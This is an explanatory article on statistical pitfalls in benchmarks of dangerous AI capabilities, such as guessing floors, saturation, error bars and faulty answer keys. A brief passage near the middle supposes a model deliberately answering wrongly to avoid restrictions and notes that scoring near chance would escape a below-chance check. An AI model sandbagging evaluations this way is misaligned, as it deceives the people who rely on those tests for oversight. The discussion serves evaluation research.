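# Floor, Ceiling and Chance-Level Effects in Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

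## Hazard tests and the groups they are meant to separate

A hazard test measures knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious harm, for example in biology, chemistry or hacking. AI companies and government institutes give these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to judge whether a model could help an attacker. The scores are useful only if they differ when ability differs, and often they do not. A test can be so hard that nearly everyone scores at the bottom (a floor effect) or so easy that nearly everyone scores at the top (a ceiling effect). On multiple-choice tests, guessing alone can also produce a fairly good score.

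A few of these tests recur in developers' safety reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. All three included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The Gemini report left out the human scores on that test, so readers cannot tell whether the model performed like a beginner or a virologist.

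### Why nobody checks these tests against real attacks

A university can check its entrance exam by comparing admitted students' exam scores with their later grades. Testers call an outside measure like these grades a criterion. The natural criterion for a hazard test would be success at an actual attack, but no one can run that study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI improves people's performance at harmful tasks, rejects direct measurement on ethical and security grounds. It recommends safer proxy tasks but warns that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. The problem extends beyond weapons. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades evaluations on several kinds of validity but omits comparison with a criterion because no gold-standard measure exists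 for the abilities in question.

Test writers therefore approximate dangerous knowledge with safer questions. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published about four thousand four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because publishing truly dangerous material would have helped attackers, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts then removed questions they still judged too sensitive, which left a private set of 122 biosecurity questions. Li and colleagues used this set as a check and found that two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones.

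This is decent evidence that the milder questions can stand in for the more hazardous ones, though it rests on two models. Because it only compares questions with other questions, it doesn't show whether someone who can answer either kind could carry out an attack.

### Known groups

Psychologists faced the same difficulty decades ago because they had no direct measure of anxiety or intelligence to check a test against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out what to do when no criterion is good enough. One of their suggestions was to compare groups that ought to differ. Their example was a questionnaire on attitudes to the church that Thurstone and Chave had designed and given to church members and to people who did not go to church. Attendance is not the same as attitude, but if the two groups had scored alike, there would have been serious reason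 to doubt that the questionnaire measured attitude.

Textbooks now call this the known-groups method. StrokEngine's *Known groups method* explains that the method also works for groups that differ in how much of a trait they have. This suits hazard tests, because skill in virology or hacking comes in degrees. The usual groups are novices and experts, or weak models and strong ones.

Failing to separate experts from novices counts against a test more than separating them counts in its favour, because the groups differ in more than laboratory skill. They also differ in their ease with jargon and their practice at exams, so a plain vocabulary test might separate them too. Even a valid test should not separate the groups perfectly. Cronbach and Meehl expected some overlap, and would have distrusted an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, since it would measure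 little except age.

Two hazard tests have separated experts from novices when people took them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave several biology tests to novices, meaning people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, who could search the internet but not use AI. Novices averaged 5.1% and experts 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern, novices averaged 10.4% and experts 31.0%. Even the experts' scores look low because these are select-all questions, where an answer counts only if the test-taker marks every true statement and no false one. Experts almost certainly do better than novices on these tests, but the size of the gap is less certain because only ten novices took the written tests,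 and they worked to a different schedule from the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

An expert baseline, the score of trained people on the same test, also depends on who counts as an expert. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology tasks that a model solves largely by writing code, took its baseline from biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience. It notes that there is no consensus on the definition of an expert and that other kinds of expert would score differently. Beating an expert baseline therefore means outscoring a particular group of people under particular conditions.

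Testers can create a known group of models by retraining them. Li and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B to suppress their hazardous knowledge while keeping their other knowledge. Zephyr's biosecurity score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, on questions where random guessing earns 25%. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Zephyr's score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% and Yi's from 72.9% to 69.0%. This comparison is cleaner than any between novices and experts, because people who differ in their knowledge of virology also differ in many other ways. However, the retraining drew on the same research papers that the question writers had used, so part of the drop is due to that overlap.

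### Terms for describing scores

An item is one question or task in a test. The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% if each question offers four options.

Item difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer an item correctly, so a high figure means an easy item. If 12 out of 40 people get a question right, its difficulty is 0.30. The figure depends on who takes the test. The same question might have a difficulty of 0.90 for a group of virologists.

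Discrimination is how well an item, or a whole test, separates test-takers of different ability. An item that 80% of experts and 20% of novices answer correctly discriminates well between them, and one that half of each group answers correctly does not discriminate at all. If the novices do better than the experts, the answer key is probably wrong.

A floor effect occurs when scores bunch at the bottom of the scale, hiding differences among weak test-takers. If preschool children take an intelligence test written for adults, nearly all of them will score near the minimum, whatever their ability. A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top. If half a class gets full marks, the exam cannot rank those students. Psychologists knew about both effects long before anyone tested a language model, and researchers who validate medical questionnaires routinely check for them.

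The score range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores being compared. If five models score between 88% and 90%, the range is two percentage points. If a tenth of the test's answer keys are also wrong, a flawless test-taker would score about 90%, which is the effective ceiling. The test is then saturated, meaning that the strongest models score so close to the effective ceiling that the test no longer ranks them.

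*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition of saturation. It distinguishes saturation from reaching human level, because models that have passed the human score may still differ measurably from one another. It calls a test stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable but score far below the ceiling, since better models may still get different scores on it.

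Their measure of saturation divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance in the choice of questions would produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is S = exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. On a test of 400 items with the best model at 90% and the fifth at 88%, S is about 0.96. With the fifth at 70%, it drops to about 0.07. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

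That count depends heavily on how the index treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues put the square root of the number of items into the formula, so 400 items count as 20. With all 400, the two-point gap gives an S of only 0.44. When they used the full counts on their own data, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category of saturation. The index also measures how closely scores bunch together, regardless of whether they are high or low. Five models bunched at 4% would look as saturated as five at 96%, although on a hazard test the first group would have shown almost none of the tested knowledge and the second almost all of it.

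### Four groups and three tests

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Four groups of rising ability (novices, experts, an older AI model and a newer one) take an easy, a medium and a very hard test, each with 100 four-option questions. Two groups count as separated if their scores differ by at least 15 points, because luck alone rarely produces a gap that large on 100 questions.

| Test | Novices | Experts | Older model | Newer model | Pairs it separates |
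|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 96% | 97% | 98% | Novices from each of the others |
| Medium | 27% | 55% | 90% | 94% | Every pair except the two models |
| Very hard | 25% | 26% | 28% | 60% | The newer model from each of the others |

No test separates all six pairs. The easy test has a ceiling effect for every group except the novices, and the very hard test has a floor effect for every group except the newer model. The medium test comes closest, but it doesn't separate the pair that may matter most to a developer deciding on a release.

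Suppose a tester runs the known-groups check only on people. The easy test passes, with a 36-point gap between novices and experts, and the very hard test fails, with a one-point gap. If the tester then discards the very hard test, they lose the only one of the three tests that can rank the two models.

Pooling all 300 questions would separate every pair of models. The averages become 37%, 59%, 72% and 84%, and with three times as many questions, luck rarely accounts for a difference of more than about 8 points. But the 32-point gap between the top two models on the very hard test shrinks to 12 points in the pool, because the other 200 questions, which the developer still has to run, carry almost no information about that pair.

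### Discrimination belongs to a level of ability

The claim that a test discriminates well is incomplete unless it specifies which groups the test separates. A test can separate novices from experts very well and still give no information about how two frontier models, the most capable models of their day, differ. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together, makes this point precise, but raw scores are enough to show it.

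On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices and experts studied by Zhang and colleagues scored 20.6 points apart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives results for 13 models on the same test, all above the experts' 31%. The models' scores range from 48.3% to 61%, so neighbouring models are about one point apart on average. The wide gap between novices and experts is not evidence that a model scoring 61% knows more about pathogens than one scoring 60%.

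In the same report, Beam scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, tied for third place with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer used only the 107 questions that need no images, so each question is worth almost a full point, and the standard error of a score near 52% is about 5 points. Two models' totals would have to differ by about 13 points to show convincingly which model was better, or somewhat less if their answers are compared question by question. Beam's lead over the 21.1% expert reference is 30.9 points, far more than luck in the choice of questions would produce, so a single run is enough to compare Beam with the experts but not to settle its rank among other models.

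Testers could try to repeat the known-groups check on frontier models instead of people, but they would need two models whose order in virology they already knew. They could assume that a newer model knows more than the one it replaced. That is usually reasonable, but less certain than assuming that a virologist knows more virology than a philosophy graduate. Cronbach and Meehl describe how psychologists initially valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, and later trusted the scale over the teachers. Testers might similarly come to trust a hazard test because it ranks people correctly, and then use it to rank models that outscore those people. The very hard test in the invented example is a reason for caution, since its results with people gave no indication of how it would perform with the two models.

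## 2023 and 2024: four-option questions and the guessing floor

The early public hazard tests were multiple-choice exams, on which a person who knows nothing can expect to earn some marks by guessing. The best known is WMDP, from March 2024. Developers used it alongside two science exams, GPQA and LAB-Bench. These cover general research skills and knowledge rather than weapons.

### WMDP, GPQA and LAB-Bench

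The final version of Li and colleagues' WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions, down from 4,157 in their first draft. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety report on its own model, lists 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues compared models with one another and with chance, but not with people.

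Their scores are now history. They come from the draft version and from models of 2023:

| Part of WMDP | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.5% | 76.3% | 81.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 42.9% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| Chemistry | 44.2% | 54.4% | 59.7% |

The biology part was already fairly easy for GPT-4, and later models' scores have clustered near the top. The cybersecurity part was much harder, perhaps because nearly half of its draft questions required interpreting code or captured network traffic.

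Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score might still be harmless because it might not be able to combine its knowledge into a working plan. If they are right, WMDP is best suited to ruling out dangerous capabilities. The bottom of the scale is then the most important part, but it is also where guessing distorts scores most.

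GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein and colleagues, who released it in 2023, wanted questions that a web search would not answer. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant subject scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. GPQA therefore had a known-groups comparison, which WMDP lacked. GPT-4 scored 39%.

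LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research, such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences. Biologists generally outscored that year's models. Each question has an option to decline to answer, so the chance level depends on how the test-taker uses it.

### How guessing compresses the scale

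Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If a blind guess succeeds with probability c, the expected score is

k + (1 − k)c = c + (1 − c)k.

With four options, c is 0.25. On average, someone who knows nothing scores 25%, someone who knows a fifth of the answers scores 40%, and someone who knows three fifths scores 70%. Guessing helps the weakest test-takers most because they have the most questions left to guess. A 10-point difference in knowledge therefore becomes a 7.5-point difference in score.

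Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (score − c)/(1 − c).

By this formula, GPT-4 knew about 75% of the answers on WMDP's biology part but only 36% on its cybersecurity part. On GPQA, the correction lowers the experts' score from 65% to 53%, GPT-4's from 39% to 19%, and that of people from other fields from 34% to 12%. This makes it much clearer how few questions people from other fields could answer, even with half an hour and a search engine.

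However, the correction cannot recover the information lost to guessing. It increases both the gap between two scores and the random error in each score by a third, so the two test-takers are as hard to tell apart as before.

The only remedy within this format is to ask more questions. Suppose a tester wants to separate a group that knows 10% of the answers from one that knows 20%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none (5% significance). If the two expected scores are p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each group is roughly

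n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

If nobody can guess the answers, the expected scores are 10% and 20%, and n is 196. With four options, the expected scores are 32.5% and 40%, and n is about 640. The narrower gap between the scores multiplies n by 1.8, because the formula squares the gap. Guessing also adds random variation to both scores, which multiplies n by 1.8 again.

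The tester would have only about a 61% chance of detecting the difference with the 408 questions in WMDP's chemistry part, and about a 65% chance with GPQA's 448. These figures assume that all answers are independent. Comparing the groups question by question usually requires fewer questions.

Guessing does little harm when the groups' scores are far apart. Experts and non-experts differ by 31 points on GPQA, and about 37 questions would be enough to separate them. GPT-4 and the non-experts differ by only 5 points, which could easily be luck on a test of 448 questions. So in 2023 a four-option test could easily distinguish an expert from a non-expert, but it was hard to tell from one whether a model knew more than a non-expert with a search engine.

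The formula also treats knowledge as all or nothing. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every question, but can't choose between the other two, will score 50%. The correction will credit them with knowing a third of the answers, although they don't know any. It isn't obvious how a hazard test should score such a person. They couldn't carry out a difficult procedure alone, but they would make fewer mistakes than a complete beginner.

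### Letting the test-taker decline

An option to decline lowers the chance level only for test-takers who use it. Suppose two models can each answer 20% of a set of questions without guessing, and each question has four ordinary options and a fifth for declining. One model declines the remaining questions, so it gets 20% of all the questions right and 100% of those it attempts. The other guesses at random among the four ordinary options, so on average it gets 40% right by either measure.

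For LAB-Bench, FutureHouse reported both accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that guesses when unsure can have twice the accuracy of one that declines, but much lower precision, even if both know the same amount. A model that knows nothing can have an accuracy anywhere from 0%, if it always declines, to about 25%, if it always guesses. Comparing two models' accuracy therefore requires knowing how often each of them declined.

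School exams sometimes offset guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. With four options and a penalty of a third of a mark, a blind guess gains one mark a quarter of the time and loses a third of a mark three quarters of the time. The average is zero, the same as for leaving the question blank, although a guesser's total still varies more from luck.

Test writers can also remove the options. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, requires test-takers to write their own answers, and models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original. This drop does not isolate the effect of guessing, because the new tasks are also more realistic and often require the model to find or read files.

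### Why the floor is often above 25%

A test-taker who doesn't know the answer can still do better than random guessing. People who write multiple-choice questions often make the correct option the longest, because they add qualifications until it is strictly true. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

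They also gave three language models the four options without the question, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, probably didn't get its score by memorising answers, because its reported knowledge cutoff is three months before WMDP came out. All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, this would have happened on only about 180, so they were probably relying on many of the same clues.

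The effective chance level is the score a test-taker can reach without the tested knowledge, by guessing and using clues in the wording. For WMDP's biology part, 46% is a better estimate of this level than the 50% to 55% that models scored without seeing the questions. The 46% comes from always choosing the longest option, which requires no biology, whereas the models may have used some real knowledge. For example, if three options are false statements about viruses and the fourth is true, a virologist can pick the true one without seeing the question.

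A higher floor makes weak test-takers even harder to separate:

| Chance of guessing an unknown answer | Score if 10% known | Score if 20% known | Answers needed from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 196 |
| 25% | 32.5% | 40.0% | about 640 |
| 46% | 51.4% | 56.8% | about 1,330 |

The last figure is more than the number of biology questions in WMDP.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. Based on their published figures, the same models would still get between 27% and 34% of the rest right this way. That is much closer to the 25% expected by chance, but it probably understates the clues that remain, because the questions were chosen for removal using these models' answers. A different model might find clues that they missed.

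O'Brien and colleagues also had a good set of known groups on which to try the shorter test. They had trained one model on ordinary text and others on text from which they had filtered out documents related to biological threats. The filtered models should know less of what WMDP tests, and they did score lower:

| Training text | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
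|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Lightly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Heavily filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered models scored about 40% on the full test, which suggests that a model with little of the tested knowledge can score well above 25%. Surprisingly, the guessable questions separated the models better than the others did. The gap between the ordinary and the heavily filtered model is 24 points on the guessable questions and less than 9 on the rest. The guessable questions may be easier, or recognising the right option may require some knowledge of biology. Either way, removing them makes a low score easier to interpret but discards questions that distinguished these models well. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one model for each kind of training text.

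Testers can also remove clues by hiding the options. For 1,076 of the questions, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the four together. The most probable of the four counts as the model's answer, so chance is still 25%. On the ordinary test, a small Google model, Gemma-3 4B, scored 8 points higher than the unfiltered model. With the options hidden, both scored about 36%. Much of Gemma's lead may therefore have come from being better at comparing options.

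The evidence of length clues in the cybersecurity part is weaker. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a model forget certain facts and then retrained it on other facts from the same field. Scores on some questions about the forgotten facts rose again, either because the knowledge had survived or because the model had become better at guessing. Among the 21 questions with rising scores, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions.

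But the rest were only seven questions, so 14% is a single question. If answer length had nothing to do with rising scores, a gap this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in eleven. Sondej and Yang also checked length only after a language model had looked for patterns in the same questions and suggested that the correct answers tended to be the most detailed. The 52% is still informative, since it is about twice the share expected if length were no clue. It supports the view that some of these questions are guessable, but not the claim that guessing explains why their scores rose.

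### What a score near 25% can mean

On WMDP's biology part, a model that is ignorant of the subject but otherwise capable should score above 25% because it can use the clues, so a score near 25% suggests more than ignorance. The retrained versions of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored only about 30%, well below the score from always choosing the longest option on the final version. Zephyr also fell from 52.4% to 22.9% on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory. The retraining seems to have disrupted the models' handling of the whole subject instead of removing only dangerous facts. That makes the retrained models poor substitutes for human novices, who can still notice that one option is longer than the others.

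A model may also refuse to answer, and the effect on its score depends on how the test is marked. Li and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so refusals couldn't appear in the results. Because a retrained model might still contain the knowledge without showing it in its answers, they also trained a simple classifier to pick out the correct answers from the model's internal activity. The classifier did only slightly better than chance.

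If testers mark written replies instead, a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. A model that can answer 60% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest would score 70%. If it refuses 64% of the questions at random, it scores about 25%, the same as a model that guesses every answer. Publishing the refusal rate removes most of this ambiguity. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions, so refusals lowered its score by less than two points in either subject.

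A model may also fail to follow the answer format. One that always replies "A" will score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Testers can check for this with harmless questions in the same format. Zephyr's overall MMLU score barely fell after retraining, so the model could evidently still handle four-option questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked more directly by training their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. The filtered and unfiltered models both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

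Sometimes the developer has blocked the knowledge without removing it. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a classifier flags questions on forbidden topics and a second step garbles them before the model processes them, leaving the model unchanged. The developer can adjust the garbling until the answers look like random guesses. While the classifier works, a user who can only send questions gets no more from the model than if it lacked the knowledge. But the score doesn't show what someone with a copy of the model could learn by bypassing the classifier.

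Further training can help show whether a model lacks knowledge or has it but is blocked from using it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had learned the material and then received training to disrupt their use of it. Both initially scored low. After more training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught them nothing about biological threats, the disrupted models' scores rose quickly, but the filtered models' scores did not. A low score is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if it stays low after this kind of training.

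Finally, a model able to answer correctly might deliberately give wrong answers, for example if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. If it answered at random, its total would look the same as that of a model that couldn't answer correctly.

### Scores below chance

A model that deliberately avoids the right answers will reveal that it knows them by scoring below chance. Suppose it knows 60 answers out of 100, chooses a wrong option on each of those and guesses the other 40. It will score about 10%. Blind guessing on 100 four-option questions scores 12% or lower only about once in a thousand attempts.

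A score far below 25% therefore has some cause other than ignorance, though not necessarily deception. The model may have refused many questions, the marking program may have failed to read its replies, or the answer key may be wrong. The wrong options may also match a common misconception, in which case the model has false beliefs about the subject rather than no knowledge of it. Reading the replies will usually reveal refusals and marking errors. If the replies are clear, the key is sound, and the model does worst on questions that weaker models answer correctly, deliberate avoidance of the correct answers becomes a serious possibility.

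This check would miss a model that deliberately scored about 25% to appear ignorant, because its total would look like guessing. The check also requires a chance level well above zero. Select-all questions, which developers adopted more widely in 2025, make guessing nearly worthless, so a test needs far fewer of them to separate weak test-takers. However, scores on these questions have almost no room to fall below chance.

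## 2024 and 2025: models pass the experts and scores bunch at the top

In early 2023, language models mostly scored below human experts on multiple-choice biology tests. By mid-2025 they had overtaken the experts on most of these tests, and on several they had little room left to improve.

### When models passed the experts

On GPQA, experts scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 39%. Models reached the human level within a year of the test's 2023 release, according to Transformer's news article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. That comparison covers all of GPQA's subjects, not just biology.

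Models approached expert scores just as quickly on LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about errors in laboratory protocols, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. In April 2025, AI Frontiers' commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported a score of 78% for OpenAI's o3.

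WMDP had no human baseline when it came out in March 2024. In the paper that introduced it, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology part. AI Frontiers later gave scores of 60% for experts and about 87% for OpenAI's o1, without splitting them by subject. If the 60% applies to biology, models had passed the experts' score before anyone tested experts on the test. The expert score was also only 14 points above the score from always choosing the longest option.

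| Test | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, all subjects | 65% | 39% (GPT-4, 2023), level with experts within a year |
| LAB-Bench, protocol questions | about 79% | 75% (o1-preview, September 2024), 78% (o3, April 2025) |
| WMDP | 60% | about 87% (o1, by April 2025) |

In June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight AI companies' tests for biological risk. Ho and Berg found published tests from only four of the companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common public question sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

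Ho and Berg charted scores over time on these and several other tests, including GPQA's biology questions. On most of them, models had clearly passed the experts and were approaching full marks. Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not the Virology Capabilities Test.

They set no numerical criterion for saturation, and it is unclear whether LAB-Bench's protocol questions are saturated. A score of 78% is level with the experts but far below 100%. The two scores in the table may not be comparable, because OpenAI also used its own version of these questions without answer options.

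Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because the model had beaten the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, so the test would be saturated only if about half its questions were faulty, which they found implausible.

Companies kept using the older tests. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reported biology capabilities well above human expert baselines, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still has a section on WMDP. Anthropic listed part of LAB-Bench among its biological risk tests for Claude Opus 4. In a later report, Anthropic included LAB-Bench's figure-reading questions and a subset of GPQA in its chapter on general capabilities. Ho and Berg suggest two reasons for keeping such tests: they already exist, and they allow comparisons between companies.

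### A two-point gap on a hundred questions

Suppose one model gets 95 out of 100 questions right and another gets 97. If they answered separate random sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.97 × 0.03/100) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points, which is more than the gap itself. Even if 95% and 97% are the models' true scores, the weaker model would come out ahead in about 18% of such comparisons and tie in another 11%.

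The sample-size formula used earlier for guessing shows how long the test would have to be. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 5% significance, each model must answer

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03)/0.02² ≈ 1,500

questions. WMDP's biology part has 1,273, and the whole of GPQA has 448.

Random error is smaller near the top of the scale than in the middle. On 100 questions, the standard error of a single score is 5 points at 50% and 2.2 points at 95%. But the gaps between models shrink faster than the random error does. A model that cuts the error rate from 50% to 25% gains 25 points, and 55 questions per model are enough to detect that. Cutting it from 5% to 2.5% also halves the errors, but it gains only 2.5 points and takes about 900 questions per model to detect.

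Larger tests should therefore stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among larger tests, but partly because their index treats larger tests as less noisy. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 28 tests with fixed answer options and the 31 with open-ended answers.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Developers usually give both models the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the differences between the two models' scores on each question. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. If the scores are positively correlated, the variance of the average difference falls by twice their covariance divided by the number of questions.

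With answers marked right or wrong, only the questions that exactly one model gets right can show which is better. Call the share that only the weaker model misses b, and the share that only the stronger model misses c. The number of questions needed is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²]/(b − c)².

For true scores of 95% and 97%, the answer depends on how far the models' mistakes overlap:

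| Missed by both | Missed only by the weaker model | Missed only by the stronger model | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 3% | about 1,560 |
| 2% | 3% | 1% | about 780 |
| 3% | 2% | 0% | about 380 |

Pairing can cut the number of questions needed to a quarter, but 100 is still too few. Even in the bottom row, where the stronger model correctly answers every question the weaker one does, they would differ on only two questions. If the models were equally good, both of those questions would favour the same model half the time. For the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, at least six questions would have to favour one model, with none favouring the other.

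Testers can also run each question several times and average the results, which reduces the noise from a model's varying answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions of widely varying difficulty, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also reports large gains from combining pairing with averaging. Repetition doesn't reduce the noise from which questions the writers happened to choose, and pairing is impossible for someone who has only the two published totals.

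### Error bars near 0% and 100%

The usual 95% error bar for a score p on N questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor on small tests when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, even though the model could still get similar questions wrong. If it gets 97 out of 100 right, the bar extends beyond 100%.

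Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such error bars miss the true accuracy. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for imaginary models with known accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On tests of 100 questions, error bars meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

The problem is worse than that average suggests at the extremes. A model with a true accuracy of 99% will get all 100 questions right in about 37% of tests. The error bar then has zero width and misses the true value, so the bars contain the true value only about 63% of the time.

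Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which includes every true accuracy under which the observed result would not be surprising. Its formula is

[p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))]/(1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Usual 95% error bar | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
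| 95 of 100 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 97 of 100 | 93.7% to 100.3% | 91.5% to 99.0% |

For the model with a true accuracy of 99%, Wilson intervals contain that value in about 92% of 100-question tests, which is short of 95% but much better than 63%. The 0-of-20 row also matters for hazard tests, because a model that fails every question on a 20-question test could still have a true success rate of 16%.

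Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The tester treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S correct answers out of N, the model's accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 99.9%. For two models that answered the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian comparison that accounts for the pairing.

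The two papers are compatible on large tests. Miller uses the central limit theorem throughout but assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for tests with thousands of them. Near the ceiling, the number of mistakes also matters. Even on a 1,000-question test, two mistakes are very little evidence of how often a model makes mistakes.

### Wrong answer keys and the last unsolved questions

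Better statistics can't help with a faulty answer key. Suppose a share w of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and a test-taker knows a share k of the true answers and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected score is

0.25 + (0.75 − w)k.

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, someone guessing at random still scores 25%, but someone who knows every correct answer scores 95%, which is the effective ceiling. To score higher, a model has to give wrong answers that match some of the faulty keys. It might do so by luck, because it has the same misconception as the question writer, or because the answer key was in its training data.

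Errors in the answer key can reverse the ranking of two strong models. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95. A weaker model misses two of the 95 sound questions but matches the key's wrong answer on three of the others, so it scores 96.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten major machine-learning datasets. At that rate, a flawless model would score about 96.7%, so a model at 97% would have reached the effective ceiling. The rate in hazard tests could be higher or lower. Several experts may check each question, but Ho and Berg point out that some problems in the Virology Capabilities Test are so specialised that they reach the limits of expert agreement. On such questions, it may be unclear whether the answer key is wrong.

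As a model improves, faulty questions make up a growing share of its failures. Suppose 30 of a test's 1,000 questions are faulty and a model fails all 30. Those 30 are a tenth of its failures if it fails 300 questions in total, and half if it fails 60.

Yuan and colleagues checked this by giving 12 models from five companies 23,250 questions from 18 general tests that combine text with images. No model solved 695 of the questions, and human reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of those, or about 193, were defective. Some had a wrong answer key and some were ambiguous. In others, the marking program couldn't recognise a correct answer, for example one that was worded or rounded differently.

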